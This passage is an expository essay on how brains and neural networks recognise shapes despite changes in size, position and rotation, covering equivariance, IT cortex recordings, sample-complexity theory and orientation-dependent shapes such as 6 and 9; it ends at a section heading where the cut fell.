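# Size, translation and rotation invariance in biological and artificial shape recognition

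## Shape, pose and what invariance means

Invariant shape recognition is the ability to recognise a shape even when its image has changed because the shape has moved, come closer or turned. People are very good at this. A reader knows the letter R both on a page at arm's length and on a shop sign across the street. Monkeys, rats and some computer programs can also do it to some extent. The images differ far more than the ease of the task suggests. If a mug in a picture shifts sideways by its own width, none of the pixels that showed it before still do. Yet monkeys can respond to the object in a single briefly shown image after about 250 milliseconds, and people after about 350, according to DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*.

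Psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers all study invariant shape recognition, but they sometimes use the same word to mean different things. This makes it hard to follow their long-running disagreement over whether a visual system needs invariance built in or can learn it from examples.

### Shape and pose

The textbook *Statistical Shape Analysis* follows the statistician David Kendall and defines shape by subtraction: it is whatever geometrical information survives when one takes away an object's location, scale and rotation. Slide a triangle across the page, enlarge it or turn it, and its shape stays the same. Stretch it in one direction only and the shape changes. A mirror image normally counts as a different shape, since no amount of sliding, resizing or turning within the page will lay a "b" on top of a "d". (A "d" and a "p" do share a shape in many typefaces, as turning the page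 upside down shows, though no reader treats them as one letter.)

What the definition takes away is the pose: the position, size and orientation at which a shape appears.

Neuroscientists often use "shape" more loosely. *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* calls shape "not a well-defined concept" and defines shape features as the properties that most reliably distinguish objects in retinal images. Overall brightness, contrast, size and area do not qualify, because too many different objects share them. The stricter geometric definition has the advantage that one can calculate with it.

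### Transformations and orbits

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. A transformation T takes an image x and returns a new image Tx. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, describe the computation as a look-up, in which each location p in the new image gets its brightness from the location in x that T moved to p. For a shift by a distance t, this gives (Tx)(p) = x(p − t). For an enlargement by a factor s about the origin, (Tx)(p) = x(p/s). For a rotation R, (Tx)(p) = x(R⁻¹p), where R⁻¹ is the reverse rotation.

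On a pixel grid, only a few of these operations are exact, such as shifting an image by a whole number of pixels or rotating a square image by 90 degrees. When a program rotates an image by 20 degrees, most of the points it needs to sample fall between pixels, so it has to estimate their values from neighbouring pixels. The rotation also pushes the corners out of the frame, and rotating the image back does not restore them. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) gives this loss as its example of how a transformation can behave well in theory but less well in practice.

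The orbit of an image is the set of images produced by applying every transformation in some family to it. If the family contains all shifts, resizings and rotations, the orbit of a figure contains that figure in every pose. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, use the fact that such families usually form a group. Roughly, this means that doing one transformation after another is equivalent to a single transformation in the family, and that every transformation has an inverse in the family. Under a group, two orbits are either identical or have no images in common, so every possible image belongs to exactly one orbit. Two images can then be defined as showing the same shape when they lie in the same orbit.

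### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be a representation, meaning anything at all that a brain or a program computes from an image: a single number, a label, the activity of a million neurons. Then f is invariant to T if, for every image x,

f(Tx) = f(x).

It is equivariant to T if

f(Tx) = T′f(x),

where T′ is an operation on the output that depends on T but not on which image came in. Transforming the image and then computing f gives the same result as computing f first and then applying T′. An invariant output stays put when the input moves, while an equivariant one changes in a predictable way and so keeps the information about pose.

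A figure of three lit pixels is enough to show both. The left side shows an image x, and the right side shows the same image after a shift T of two columns to the right.

```
   x              Tx

. . . .        . . . .
# . . .        . . # .
# # . .        . . # #
. . . .        . . . .
```

A simple map of corners has a 1 at each location where the pixel, the one above it and the one to its right are all lit, and a 0 everywhere else. For x, the map has a single 1, in row 3 and column 1. For Tx, the 1 is in row 3 and column 3. The map has moved by the same two columns as the image, so it is equivariant, with T′ equal to T. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) calls this case same-equivariance. If the output is instead the position of the 1, it changes from (3, 1) to (3, 3), and T′ becomes "add 2 to the second number". Cohen and Welling point out that T and T′ need not be the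 same operation.

The final step keeps only the largest value on the map, which is 1 for both x and Tx. This output is invariant to the shift, but the figure's position cannot be recovered from it. Taking the maximum is one form of pooling, which combines responses from detectors of the same feature at different poses.

The output is invariant to shifts only while the figure stays within the grid. A shift of three columns would push part of the figure off the edge, and the equalities would fail. The output is not invariant to rotation, because a quarter turn of x leaves no pixel with lit neighbours both above and to the right, so the largest value drops from 1 to 0. A claim that a representation is invariant is therefore incomplete unless it names the transformation.

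Formally, invariance is the special case of equivariance in which T′ does nothing. Many computer vision papers nevertheless contrast the two terms, using "equivariant" only for outputs from which the pose can still be recovered. Others, including Lindeberg's *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* (2013), call the same property covariance. Cohen and Welling consider equivariance more useful inside a network, because a layer that receives only invariant features cannot detect whether they are arranged correctly, as an eye, a nose and a mouth must be to form a face.

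### Selectivity and tolerance

Invariance is easy to achieve without recognizing shape. A function that outputs 0 for every image is invariant to every transformation, but it cannot distinguish one shape from another. In a less extreme case, the number of lit pixels in the grid above is 3 for the figure in any position and after any quarter turn, but it is also 3 for a straight bar of three pixels.

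These functions lack selectivity, the ability to give different outputs for different shapes. Anselmi and colleagues define selectivity strictly, so that two images may receive the same output only if they lie in the same orbit. If a function is also invariant, two images receive the same output if and only if they have the same shape. The largest value on the corner map is partly selective. It separates the L-shaped figure from the bar, which scores 0, but not from a filled two-by-two-pixel square, which scores 1 like the L.

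Measured systems are rarely invariant in the exact sense either. They are better described as tolerant, meaning that their invariance holds over a limited range or to a limited degree. Neuroscientists use "tolerance" in a more specific sense for single neurons. DiCarlo and colleagues show the responses of a neuron in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT cortex, the last stage of the primate visual pathway for object recognition) to three objects at several heights in the visual field. The neuron's firing rate changed with height, but the order of the three objects, from most to least effective, stayed the same at every height tested. They call a neuron tolerant if it preserves this order, even over a limited range. On their account, recognition does not require any single neuron to be invariant, because the population as a whole can carry an object's identity along with its position and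 size.

Researchers disagree about whether selectivity and tolerance compete within single neurons. DiCarlo and colleagues cite recordings in which the most selective IT neurons were the least tolerant of changes in position, size, contrast and surrounding clutter. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* reports the opposite, that more selective neurons were better at keeping their shape preferences across changes in size, position and orientation. The choice of measure may explain some of the conflict. If a neuron's response to every object halves when the objects move, it is intolerant by firing rate but tolerant by its ranking of the objects. Rust and DiCarlo (2010) found in *Selectivity and Tolerance (‘Invariance’) Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates* that both properties rise from area V4 to IT cortex when measured across populations of neurons.

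### Size on the retina and perceptual constancy

The size of an object's image on the retina depends on the angle that the object spans at the eye. For an object of height h seen face-on at a distance d, this visual angle is

θ = 2 arctan(h / 2d).

A mug 10 cm tall at half a metre spans 2 arctan(0.1), or about 11.4 degrees of visual angle. At 5 metres it spans 2 arctan(0.01), or about 1.15 degrees, so its image is roughly a tenth as tall and covers roughly a hundredth of the area. But the mug does not appear to have shrunk. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy, meaning that an object's apparent properties stay the same although the sensation it produces has changed.

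Constancy and invariance are easy to confuse. Lindeberg, for instance, takes the stable appearance of an object that one walks towards as evidence of scale invariance. But a system can have size invariance without size constancy. A car 4.5 metres long at a distance of 50 metres and a toy car 4.5 centimetres long at half a metre both span about 5.2 degrees. A size-invariant recogniser assigns both to the same shape without estimating how large either one is. Size constancy concerns their true sizes, which an observer can only recover with some estimate of distance.

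### Turning in the picture plane and turning in depth

Picture-plane rotation turns an image like a clock hand and reveals no new surface of the object. Rotation in depth turns the object so that some surfaces come into view and others go out of view, as when someone turns a mug until its handle is hidden behind it.

Rotation in depth, unlike rotation in the picture plane, is not an operation on an image in the sense used above. Suppose two mugs look identical from the front, but one has a chip on the back. Their front views are the same image x, but their views after half a turn differ, so no rule T that takes only x as input can produce both. Anselmi and colleagues accordingly give the images of an object rotating in three dimensions as their example of transformations without a group structure. One can still ask whether a representation is invariant to rotation in depth, but the question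 is then about a set of views of one object, not a formula applied to pixels. For a small patch of surface and a small angle, rotation in depth comes closer to an operation on the image. Lindeberg treats such a change as approximately an affine transformation, which can stretch, shear and turn the patch. This covers the foreshortening that makes a tilted coin look like an ellipse.

Rotation, position and size are measured in different units, which makes it hard to say that a system copes better with one kind of change than another. In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, Ratan Murty and Arun (2017) addressed this by matching the total change in pixel brightness. They rendered ten objects, each 5.5 degrees long. Turning the objects 30 degrees in depth changed the pixels as much as shrinking them to 0.87 of their size on average, shifting them by 0.9 degrees of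 visual angle, or rotating them 11 degrees in the picture plane.

### The primate visual pathway

Most of what neuroscientists know about invariance in single neurons comes from macaque monkeys. Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and then through areas V2 and V4 to IT cortex. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, each cortical area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and activity that distinguishes between images has spread through much of IT cortex about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye. Each neuron has a receptive field, the region of the visual field that can affect it. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* (Chen and Naya, 2021) gives typical widths of 0.5 to 2 degrees in V1 near the centre of gaze, 2 to 10 degrees in V4 and 10 to 30 degrees in IT cortex.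 The mug at half a metre is therefore far too large for the receptive field of any such V1 neuron, but it fits within those of many IT neurons. Receptive fields also widen with eccentricity, the distance from the centre of gaze, so vision is sharpest in the middle.

The stimuli that neurons respond to also change from V1 to IT. V1 neurons respond to short edges and bars at particular orientations. Many V4 neurons respond to curves or corners, and neurons with these two preferences form separate clusters, according to *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*. IT neurons respond to complex shapes and whole objects. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel distinguished simple cells from complex cells in V1 and proposed that a complex cell combines the outputs of simple cells that share an orientation but differ in position, so that it responds to an edge of that orientation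 anywhere within a small region. This operation is called pooling, and Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, identify it as the insight behind many artificial vision networks.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a stack of layers, each of which slides a set of filters over its input. A filter ψ is a small grid of weights. At each position p, the network multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds up the products, Σ x(q)ψ(q − p), where q runs over the locations the filter covers. The sums form a feature map, much like the corner map above, and the next layer takes the feature maps as its input. Training sets the weights, usually by adjusting them until the network correctly labels a large collection of example images. Because every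 position shares the same filters, shifting the image shifts each feature map by the same amount, apart from effects at the edges. Cohen and Welling show that this does not extend to rotation, since rotating the image and then filtering it is not the same as filtering it and then rotating the result. Between layers, CNNs usually pool over small neighbourhoods and keep only some of the values, for example every second one in each direction, so that units in later layers have larger receptive fields.

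A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's place in the image. Then, in each layer, it updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, an operation called attention. It computes the weights from the lists themselves, so a patch showing a handle can draw heavily on a patch showing a rim across the image. Every patch can affect every other from the first layer. The place code matters a good deal for invariance because it makes the same patch produce a different input in a new place. Without it, shuffling the patches would not change a standard vision transformer's final label.

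## Why recognition seems to require invariance

In one respect recognition obviously has to be invariant. Someone who reads a shape as "R" in the corner of a page must also read it as "R" in the middle, so the final verdict has to stay the same while the image changes. The disputed claim concerns the stages before the verdict. It holds that at least one of them, serving new shapes as well as familiar ones, must respond alike wherever and however a shape appears. The argument runs as follows:

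1. A visual system must recognise shapes at poses where it has never seen them.
2. A change of pose often alters the image more than a change of shape does.
3. Storing every view of every shape would cost too much.

Therefore some stage must respond alike to all the images in a shape's orbit.

### Poses never seen before

DiCarlo and colleagues support the first premise with a thought experiment. If an object produced the same pattern on the retina at every encounter, an engineer could build a recogniser that simply looked each pattern up. This method would extend to almost any number of objects, and machines already outdo people at that kind of task. But DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, hold that people effectively never receive exactly the same retinal image twice.

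That is literally true, but an image that differs only slightly from a remembered one is not hard to recognize. The argument needs poses that are far from any the viewer has seen. Such poses are rare for familiar shapes such as mugs, which most adults have seen near and far, upright and on their side, but they are common for new shapes. Someone who meets a stranger across a table may have to recognize the same face an hour later at the far end of a corridor.

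Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, distinguish intrinsic from example-based invariance. Intrinsic invariance holds for a new shape after the viewer has seen it at one pose, because it comes from the way the viewer represents images in general. Example-based invariance holds only for shapes the viewer has seen at many poses. Han and colleagues call it computationally trivial, since any system with enough memory and training data can have it. Intrinsic invariance may be innate or may develop through experience with other shapes. People evidently have some of it, since participants who had glimpsed an unfamiliar Korean letter once could still recognise it at ten times the size.

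The first premise, then, calls for intrinsic invariance, and only in a creature or program that has to learn new shapes from few views.

### When a shift alters more pixels than a new shape

The left image below shows a vertical line of three pixels, and the middle image shows the same line one column further right. The right image shows the original line with one pixel added beside its bottom pixel, which makes an L.

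```
  line        line moved        L

. # . .        . . # .        . # . .
. # . .        . . # .        . # . .
. # . .        . . # .        . # # .
```

The line differs from its moved copy in six pixels, because three go dark and three light up, but it differs from the L in only one. Suppose a program stores the line and the L, and labels each new image by the stored image that differs from it in the fewest pixels. The moved line differs from the stored line in six pixels but from the stored L in only five, so the program answers "L".

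Thin figures are an extreme case. Moving a filled square ten pixels wide by one column changes only 20 pixels, while cutting a five-by-five notch out of its corner changes 25. Whether a change in pose or in shape alters more pixels therefore depends on how far the figure moves relative to the width of its parts, and on how alike the competing shapes are. The premise is most likely to hold for similar shapes. *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons* states that variations of one object typically change the retinal image more than a switch to another object of the same category does. Rust (2017), in *Do rats see like we see?*, adds that different objects can produce similar patterns of pixels.

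All this is evidence against matching raw pixels, but not yet evidence for invariance, because a different representation of the image might make differences in shape clearer while keeping information about pose.

### The cost of a complete set of views

Suppose a system distinguishes 20 by 20 positions, 10 sizes and 36 orientations, one for every ten degrees. Each shape then has 400 × 10 × 36 = 144,000 possible images, not counting variation in rotation in depth, lighting or background. For ten thousand shapes, the total is 1.44 billion images.

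Collecting the views would be much harder than storing them. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels takes up 1,250 bytes, so the whole collection would come to 1.8 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard disk. But the eye pauses on one spot for 200 to 500 milliseconds at a time, according to DiCarlo and colleagues. At three such fixations a second, each supplying a new view, one shape would take more than 13 hours, and ten thousand shapes would take about 23 years of sixteen-hour days. The learner would also need some way to tell which views belonged to the same shape.

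This count is right only if each stored view matches only itself. If it also matches views one step away in position, size and orientation, then 7 stored positions are enough to cover the 20 along each side of the field, 4 sizes cover all 10, and 12 orientations cover all 36. That leaves 7 × 7 × 4 × 12 = 2,352 views for each shape, about a sixtieth of the original number. This is still far too many for a face seen only once. But a small tolerance removes most of the views, which suggests that there are many possibilities between storing every view and complete invariance.

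### How many examples invariance saves

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Anselmi and colleagues conjectured in 2013 that invariance is the key to reducing the sample complexity of object recognition, and proved a version of this conjecture for shifts.

Their theorem concerns images of p by p pixels that may appear anywhere in a window of rp by rp pixels. The learner is a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the input values with a threshold. For such a learner, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the covering number, which is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the space where the images lie. If that space has d dimensions and fits in a ball of radius R, the covering number is about (R/ε)^d, and its logarithm is d·log(R/ε). So the number of examples grows in proportion to d. For raw pixels,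 d is the number of pixels in the window, r²p². For a representation that is invariant to shifts, d is only p², so the learner needs fewer labelled examples by a factor of r².

For a shape of 20 by 20 pixels in a window of 200 by 200, r is 10, and invariance reduces the number of examples needed a hundredfold, from the order of 40,000 to the order of 400. These are orders of magnitude, not predictions for a particular task. The proof covers only shifts, though Anselmi and colleagues conjecture that similar reasoning extends to other families of transformations. It also treats images as if they could fill all the available dimensions, which natural images do not, because their pixels are strongly correlated. It counts only the labelled examples needed once the learner has the invariant representation. Anselmi and colleagues suggest that a brain could acquire this representation beforehand,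 without labels, by watching other objects move and turn.

Their demonstration with cars and airplanes shows how much easier a task can become without this variation. They rendered three-dimensional models of both and used a simple classifier, which gives each test image the label of the training image that correlates with it best, pixel by pixel. In one version, the objects varied in position, size, lighting direction and rotation about any axis. In the other, all of these were held constant, and the classifier did well after one training image of each class. Because the standardised version fixed lighting and viewpoint along with position and size, the demonstration doesn't show how much each contributed. The experimenters also did the standardising themselves, which a visual system would have to do on its own.

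In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) measured the saving by counting transformations. Kernel regression predicts the value for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. They assumed that the function to be learned is exactly invariant under a group of transformations. They proved that if the group is finite, building the invariance into the measure of similarity makes n examples as useful as n times the size of the group would be without it. For a continuous family, such as all rotations, it can also reduce the number of dimensions d in the learning problem. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where s describes how smooth the function is. If s is 2, going from two dimensions to one changes the exponent from −2/3 to −4/5.

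A 200-by-200 window whose opposite edges join up has 40,000 shifts, so invariance to shifts could in principle reduce the number of examples needed by far more than a hundredfold. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) found that the gain approaches the size of the group of transformations only as the number of examples becomes large, and that it may do so very slowly for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

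Correlation between the parts of an image can also reduce the gain. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, trained two networks to imitate a fixed network that applied one filter at P positions and added up the results. One trained network also shared a single filter across positions, while the other learned a separate filter for each. When the contents of different positions were uncorrelated, the network without sharing followed the same learning curve P times more slowly, because each example trains a shared filter at all P positions but a separate filter at only one. With a correlation of 0.5 between positions, this exact relation no longer held, and at equal learning rates the network without sharing learned faster. When each network's learning rate was tuned separately, the network with sharing did better over long training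 but worse over short training. This matters in practice because neighbouring parts of natural images are strongly correlated.

Few studies have directly measured how many training examples invariance saves. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, trained small networks to label points in a ring of n alternating petals, a pattern that looks the same after a turn of 360/n degrees. Theory predicts that each doubling of n should halve the number of examples a rotation-invariant network needs, relative to an unconstrained one. Adly estimated a reduction by a factor of about 2.4 per doubling, but the more cautious of two error ranges included no saving, and a repeat with more finely spaced training-set sizes was inconclusive. A clearer result was that networks that averaged over the same number of rotations, but by the wrong angles, did worse than unconstrained networks, so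 the saving depends on having the right invariance.

Both the theorems and the measurements show that an invariance that matches the task can reduce the number of examples a learner needs, by an amount that depends on the learner, the images and how much data there is. None of them shows that a system without invariance cannot recognise shapes, though it may need more examples.

### Remembering views of familiar shapes

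For some tasks, more examples are easy to get. A machine that sorts the same 50 parts for years can see every part in every pose, and remembering those views may be enough. Han and colleagues call this example-based invariance trivial, but in doing so they accept that it works.

Storing many views of each shape stops working when the set of shapes changes. A sorting machine's thousands of views of part 50 don't directly help it recognise part 51. A neural network's learned tolerance may carry over only partly to new shapes. Han and colleagues trained a network on digits of many sizes and found that it recognised Korean letters across a change of size above chance, but less well than people did. Stored views can still help with a new shape. In the theory of Anselmi and colleagues, a system that has stored other objects at many poses can compute an invariant description of an object seen only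 once, by comparing it with all those stored views and pooling the results. Such a system still relies on invariance, which it gets from its stored views.

### Reading identity from a code that keeps the pose

A more serious objection is that, although recognizing new shapes requires something better than memory, it doesn't require an invariant representation. Perhaps only the final decision must be invariant, and the stage before it can still represent the shape's pose.

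DiCarlo and Cox develop this idea geometrically. They represent a neural population's response to an image as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron's firing rate. For the retina's output, this space has about a million dimensions. When an object moves, approaches or turns, its point moves through the space, and all the points it can reach make up the object's manifold. A manifold is the neural counterpart of an orbit, but it also includes changes of lighting and viewpoint. Recognising an object means separating its manifold from those of all other objects.

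The simplest device for that is a linear readout, which computes a weighted sum of the firing rates, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … , and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. A single neuron could do this. Geometrically, the readout places a flat boundary in the space, and it succeeds if the whole manifold of one object lies on one side and all the others lie on the other. In the retina the manifolds do not cross, but they are so curved and intertwined that no flat boundary can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox compare them to sheets of paper crumpled together. The retina's activity contains the information needed to tell the objects apart, but a linear readout cannot extract it, and on their account the visual pathway's function is to untangle the manifolds.

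A linear readout of raw pixels cannot always tell two shapes apart at every position. Take an L-shaped figure of three pixels and a straight bar of three pixels, on a grid whose opposite edges join up, and move each figure through every position. Each pixel of a figure visits every place on the grid once, so the readout's scores for that figure, added up over all positions, equal three times the sum of the weights. The L and the bar therefore have the same average score for any choice of weights, and no threshold can lie below every score of one and above every score of the other. Separating them requires a nonlinear step between the pixels and the readout.

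That step need not discard the pose, however. Imagine two neurons that both fire more for shape A than for shape B. Neuron 1 also prefers the right side of the visual field and neuron 2 the left:

| Shape and position | Neuron 1 (spikes per second) | Neuron 2 (spikes per second) | Sum | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3 degrees left | 10 | 16 | 26 | −6 |
| A, 3 degrees right | 16 | 10 | 26 | 6 |
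| B, 3 degrees left | 4 | 10 | 14 | −6 |
| B, 3 degrees right | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |

Neither neuron is invariant or can identify the shape alone, since each fires at 10 spikes per second both for A on one side and for B on the other. But the sum of their firing rates gives the shape at either position, and the difference gives the position for either shape. In a larger simulation, DiCarlo and Cox compared a population of perfectly invariant neurons with one whose neurons had broad but limited tolerance. A flat boundary separated two faces in both populations. The invariant population collapsed each face's manifold to a point and lost the pose information, while the tolerant population kept it. They therefore regard the limited receptive fields of real IT neurons as an advantage.

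Recordings from monkeys support this idea. In a 2005 experiment that DiCarlo and Cox describe, Hung and colleagues applied linear readouts to the firing rates of about 200 IT neurons. The readouts accurately identified an object's category within 300 milliseconds of the image appearing, despite changes in position and size. More powerful nonlinear classifiers did little better, and linear ones failed on a simulated V1 population of the same size, so the success came from the format of the IT responses rather than the decoder. DiCarlo and colleagues report nearly perfect generalisation from a few hundred IT neurons across shifts of 1.5 and 3 degrees and two- and threefold changes of size. These ranges are moderate, and the monkeys had no explicit training on the objects. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (Tafazoli, Safaai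 and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar trend in rats. Objects were easier to separate linearly in a later visual area than in V1, and the later area generalised better to new views.

*Invariant visual object recognition* (2015), a paper on biologically plausible models, does not accept the shift of emphasis from neurons to readouts. It insists that a model must produce single neurons that are invariant to position, view and rotation, and that a powerful decoder placed after the model is no substitute. This is a reasonable demand on models of IT cortex, since some IT neurons do respond in that way. But a theory of the monkey brain may have to explain more than recognition strictly requires. Also, a readout that computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold is hardly a powerful decoder.

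A code that carries the pose can be harder to learn from than an invariant one. Suppose that a learner sees A and B once each, both on the left, and puts its boundary halfway between the two patterns of firing. It then tests whether the sum exceeds 20, which separates A from B at every position. Now suppose that it sees A on the left and B on the right. Neuron 1 fired at 10 both times, so the learner ignores it and tests only whether neuron 2 exceeds 10. When A is 3 degrees to the right, neuron 2 fires at exactly 10, which leaves the learner undecided, and if the trend continues it will mistake A for B anywhere further out. The correct boundary still exists, but two examples at unmatched positions did not reveal it. An invariant code would have prevented the mistake. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* (2021) argues similarly that if neurons represent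 a person's identity invariantly, any reward the next brain region learns to associate with that person carries over automatically to other views.

In *Linear readout of object manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2016) analysed how the number of manifolds that a linear readout can separate depends on their size, dimension and shape. Complete invariance is the limiting case in which each manifold shrinks to a point. So the objection shows that individual neurons, and even whole populations, need not ignore pose, but recognition still needs a code in which one simple boundary, found from a few examples, holds across many poses.

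### Tolerance over the range met in life

The word "all" in the conclusion is also too strong. No physical system can respond alike to a shape at every size, because a shape far enough away is too small for the eye or camera to resolve. Anselmi and colleagues therefore give each unit in their model a limited window on the orbit, within which its response can be invariant. Responding alike across the whole orbit would also be a mistake for shapes such as "d" and "p", which are rotations of each other.

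A limited range of transformations can still bring most of the benefit. Bietti and colleagues extended their results to sets of transformations that do not form a group, such as small deformations, and found similar savings that depend on the size of the set. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) shows that too wide a range can hurt. It studies data augmentation, which means training a network on transformed copies of its images, and derives a bound on how much worse the network will do on new images than on its training images. A wider range of transformations makes the network depend less on the particular images it trained on, but it also makes those images less like the ones the network will meet. The bound is lowest at a moderate range, and in experiments on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the bound tracked the measured gap.

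The range of sizes, positions and orientations that recognition must tolerate depends on the shape and on what the viewer encounters. A mug's image on the retina may vary tenfold in size and fall anywhere in the visual field, but viewers rarely see a mug upside down. A range learned from familiar shapes may not suit a new one. Someone who has seen only upright faces may not recognize a face rotated by 90 degrees, and a system that must do so needs to get its tolerance from something other than past experience with faces.

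### Moving the eyes

People can look straight at a shape, so they do not have to recognise it at every position on the retina. In the count above, this would divide the 144,000 views of each shape by 400, leaving 360. Moving the eyes this way is a form of canonicalisation, which means transforming an input to a standard pose before recognising it. Han and colleagues think human vision depends on canonicalisation more than current neural networks do, because their participants tolerated changes of size well but changes of position only within limits.

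Eye movements do not remove the need for invariance entirely. They do not correct for size or orientation, though a viewer can adjust these somewhat by walking closer or tilting the head. The eye also has to land accurately, and in the three-pixel example an error of one column was enough to turn a line into an "L". Before the eye can move to an object, the visual system has to detect and locate it anywhere in the visual field. Eye movements are also too slow for some recognition. DiCarlo and colleagues note that people and monkeys can recognise objects in images that follow one another at less than 100 milliseconds each, and the Korean letters that Han and colleagues used appeared for 33 milliseconds, too short a time for the eyes to move. Recognition in such a short time relies on whatever tolerance the visual system already has.

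### The requirement in a weaker form

The premises support a narrower requirement than the original conclusion. To recognise new shapes after a few views, a system needs a stage at which a simple rule, learned at one or a few poses, still gives the right answer across the range of poses the system will encounter. This stage may still encode pose, and it may fail outside that range. A system that encounters only shapes it has already seen at many poses can rely on memory instead.

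## Shapes whose identity depends on orientation, handedness or size

In many typefaces, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. The two digits then have the same shape in the strict sense, so a reader whose recognition was completely invariant to rotation could not tell them apart.

A rotation-invariant representation is the same for a 6 and a 9, so any later stage that takes it as input must give both digits the same label, and training those later stages further cannot help. A representation is over-invariant for a task when it stays the same under a transformation that changes the right answer.

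### Digits and letters

A 9 is still a 9 when it is shifted, enlarged or tilted by 20 degrees, but it becomes a 6 when turned upside down. Some tolerance of rotation is therefore useful, but it must be less than 90 degrees in either direction, because at 90 degrees the figure is equally far from an upright 9 and an upright 6. Makers of billiard balls underline both digits because a ball has no fixed top.

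The letters b, d, p and q differ by reflection as well as rotation. In a plain typeface, reflecting b left to right gives d, reflecting it top to bottom gives p, and rotating it by 180 degrees gives q. A system invariant only to rotation therefore confuses b with q and d with p. A system invariant only to left-right reflection confuses b with d and p with q, and a system with both invariances cannot distinguish any of the four letters.

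Whether b, d, p and q should count as the same shape depends on the task. A machine that packs wooden letters into fitted trays can treat all four as one piece if it can flip them over. If the letters are painted on one side only, it can treat b and q as one piece, but not b and d. A reading program has to distinguish all four.

### Square and diamond

People call a square a diamond when it stands on one corner. The physicist Ernst Mach used this example in *The Analysis of Sensations* to distinguish geometrical similarity from the similarity that people see immediately. Mach held that people see this second kind only when the corresponding lines of two figures also run in the same directions. Moving or resizing a square keeps its lines in the same directions, but turning it 45 degrees does not.

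Turning a figure could affect its perceived shape because it changes the image on the retina or because it changes the figure's orientation relative to the room. Rock (1997), in *Orientation and Form*, described a simple way to separate the two. If you tape a paper square to a wall and tilt your head 45 degrees, your retina receives the image of a diamond, but you still see a square. Likewise, a diamond still looks like a diamond when you tilt your head.

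Experiments by the psychologist Irvin Rock and colleagues had the same result. Participants first saw unfamiliar figures while sitting upright, and some then rested their heads sideways on the table for the test. Those with tilted heads recognised figures that had kept their orientation in the room about as well as upright participants did, but often missed figures that had turned along with their heads. Other figures were ambiguous, such as one that looks like a map of the United States one way up and a bearded man when turned 90 degrees. About 80 percent of participants with tilted heads reported only the version upright in the room.

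Rock concluded that the visual system describes a figure relative to the top, bottom and sides it assigns to it, usually based on gravity and the visible surroundings. Instructions can change this assignment. People misled about which part was the top often failed to recognise a figure even in the orientation in which they had first seen it.

The same 45-degree rotation on the retina therefore changes the percept when the figure turns but not when the head turns. The visual system cannot distinguish these cases from the figure's retinal image alone. It also needs information about the tilt of the head or which way is up in the room.

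Retinal orientation still matters for some shapes, including words and faces. People reading on their side in bed tilt the book, and faces are hard to recognise when they are upside down on the retina, whichever way up they are in the room. Rock proposed that the visual system corrects the retinal image for head tilt, but can correct only a small part of it at a time. A handwritten word has many parts to correct, and an upside-down "u" looks like an "n" if it is left uncorrected.

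Rock and Nijhawan (1989), in *Regression to Egocentrically Determined Description of Form Under Conditions of Inattention*, tested whether this correction requires attention. Participants viewed 12 abstract figures with their heads tilted 90 degrees, then took a recognition test sitting upright. Those who had attended to the figures recognised 64.6 percent of the ones that kept their orientation in the room and 38.5 percent of those that kept their orientation on the retina. Another group had compared clusters of dots beside the figures instead, and they recognised 50.8 percent of the figures that kept their room orientation and 67.5 percent of those that kept their retinal orientation. Comparisons within each group are more reliable than comparisons between them, because the distracted group saw each figure three times instead of once and also mistook more new figures for old ones (22.5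 percent against 8.3 percent). The reversal supports the idea that people first describe a shape by its orientation on the retina, and that attention then corrects this description.

Gravity contributes to the correction too. According to *Mach's square-or-diamond phenomenon in microgravity during parabolic flight*, people who were briefly weightless judged whether the figure was a square or a diamond by its orientation relative to their heads. A rectangular frame around the figure affected what they saw on the ground but made no significant difference in flight.

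### Left and right hands

A left hand stays a left hand however one moves, enlarges or turns it, in the picture plane or in depth, but reflection makes it a right hand. Corballis (2018), in *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, notes that one would have to rotate a hand in four-dimensional space to match it to the other. Similarly, to match a cut-out "b" to a "d", one has to turn it over through a third dimension. For a hand, the extra dimension would be a fourth coordinate, w. A half turn that takes (x, y, z, w) to (−x, y, z, −w) is a rotation in that space, and since w is 0 at every point of the hand, the result is the hand's mirror image.

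Someone counting the hands in a photograph should ignore reflection, while someone choosing a glove should not.

### A toy car beside a real one

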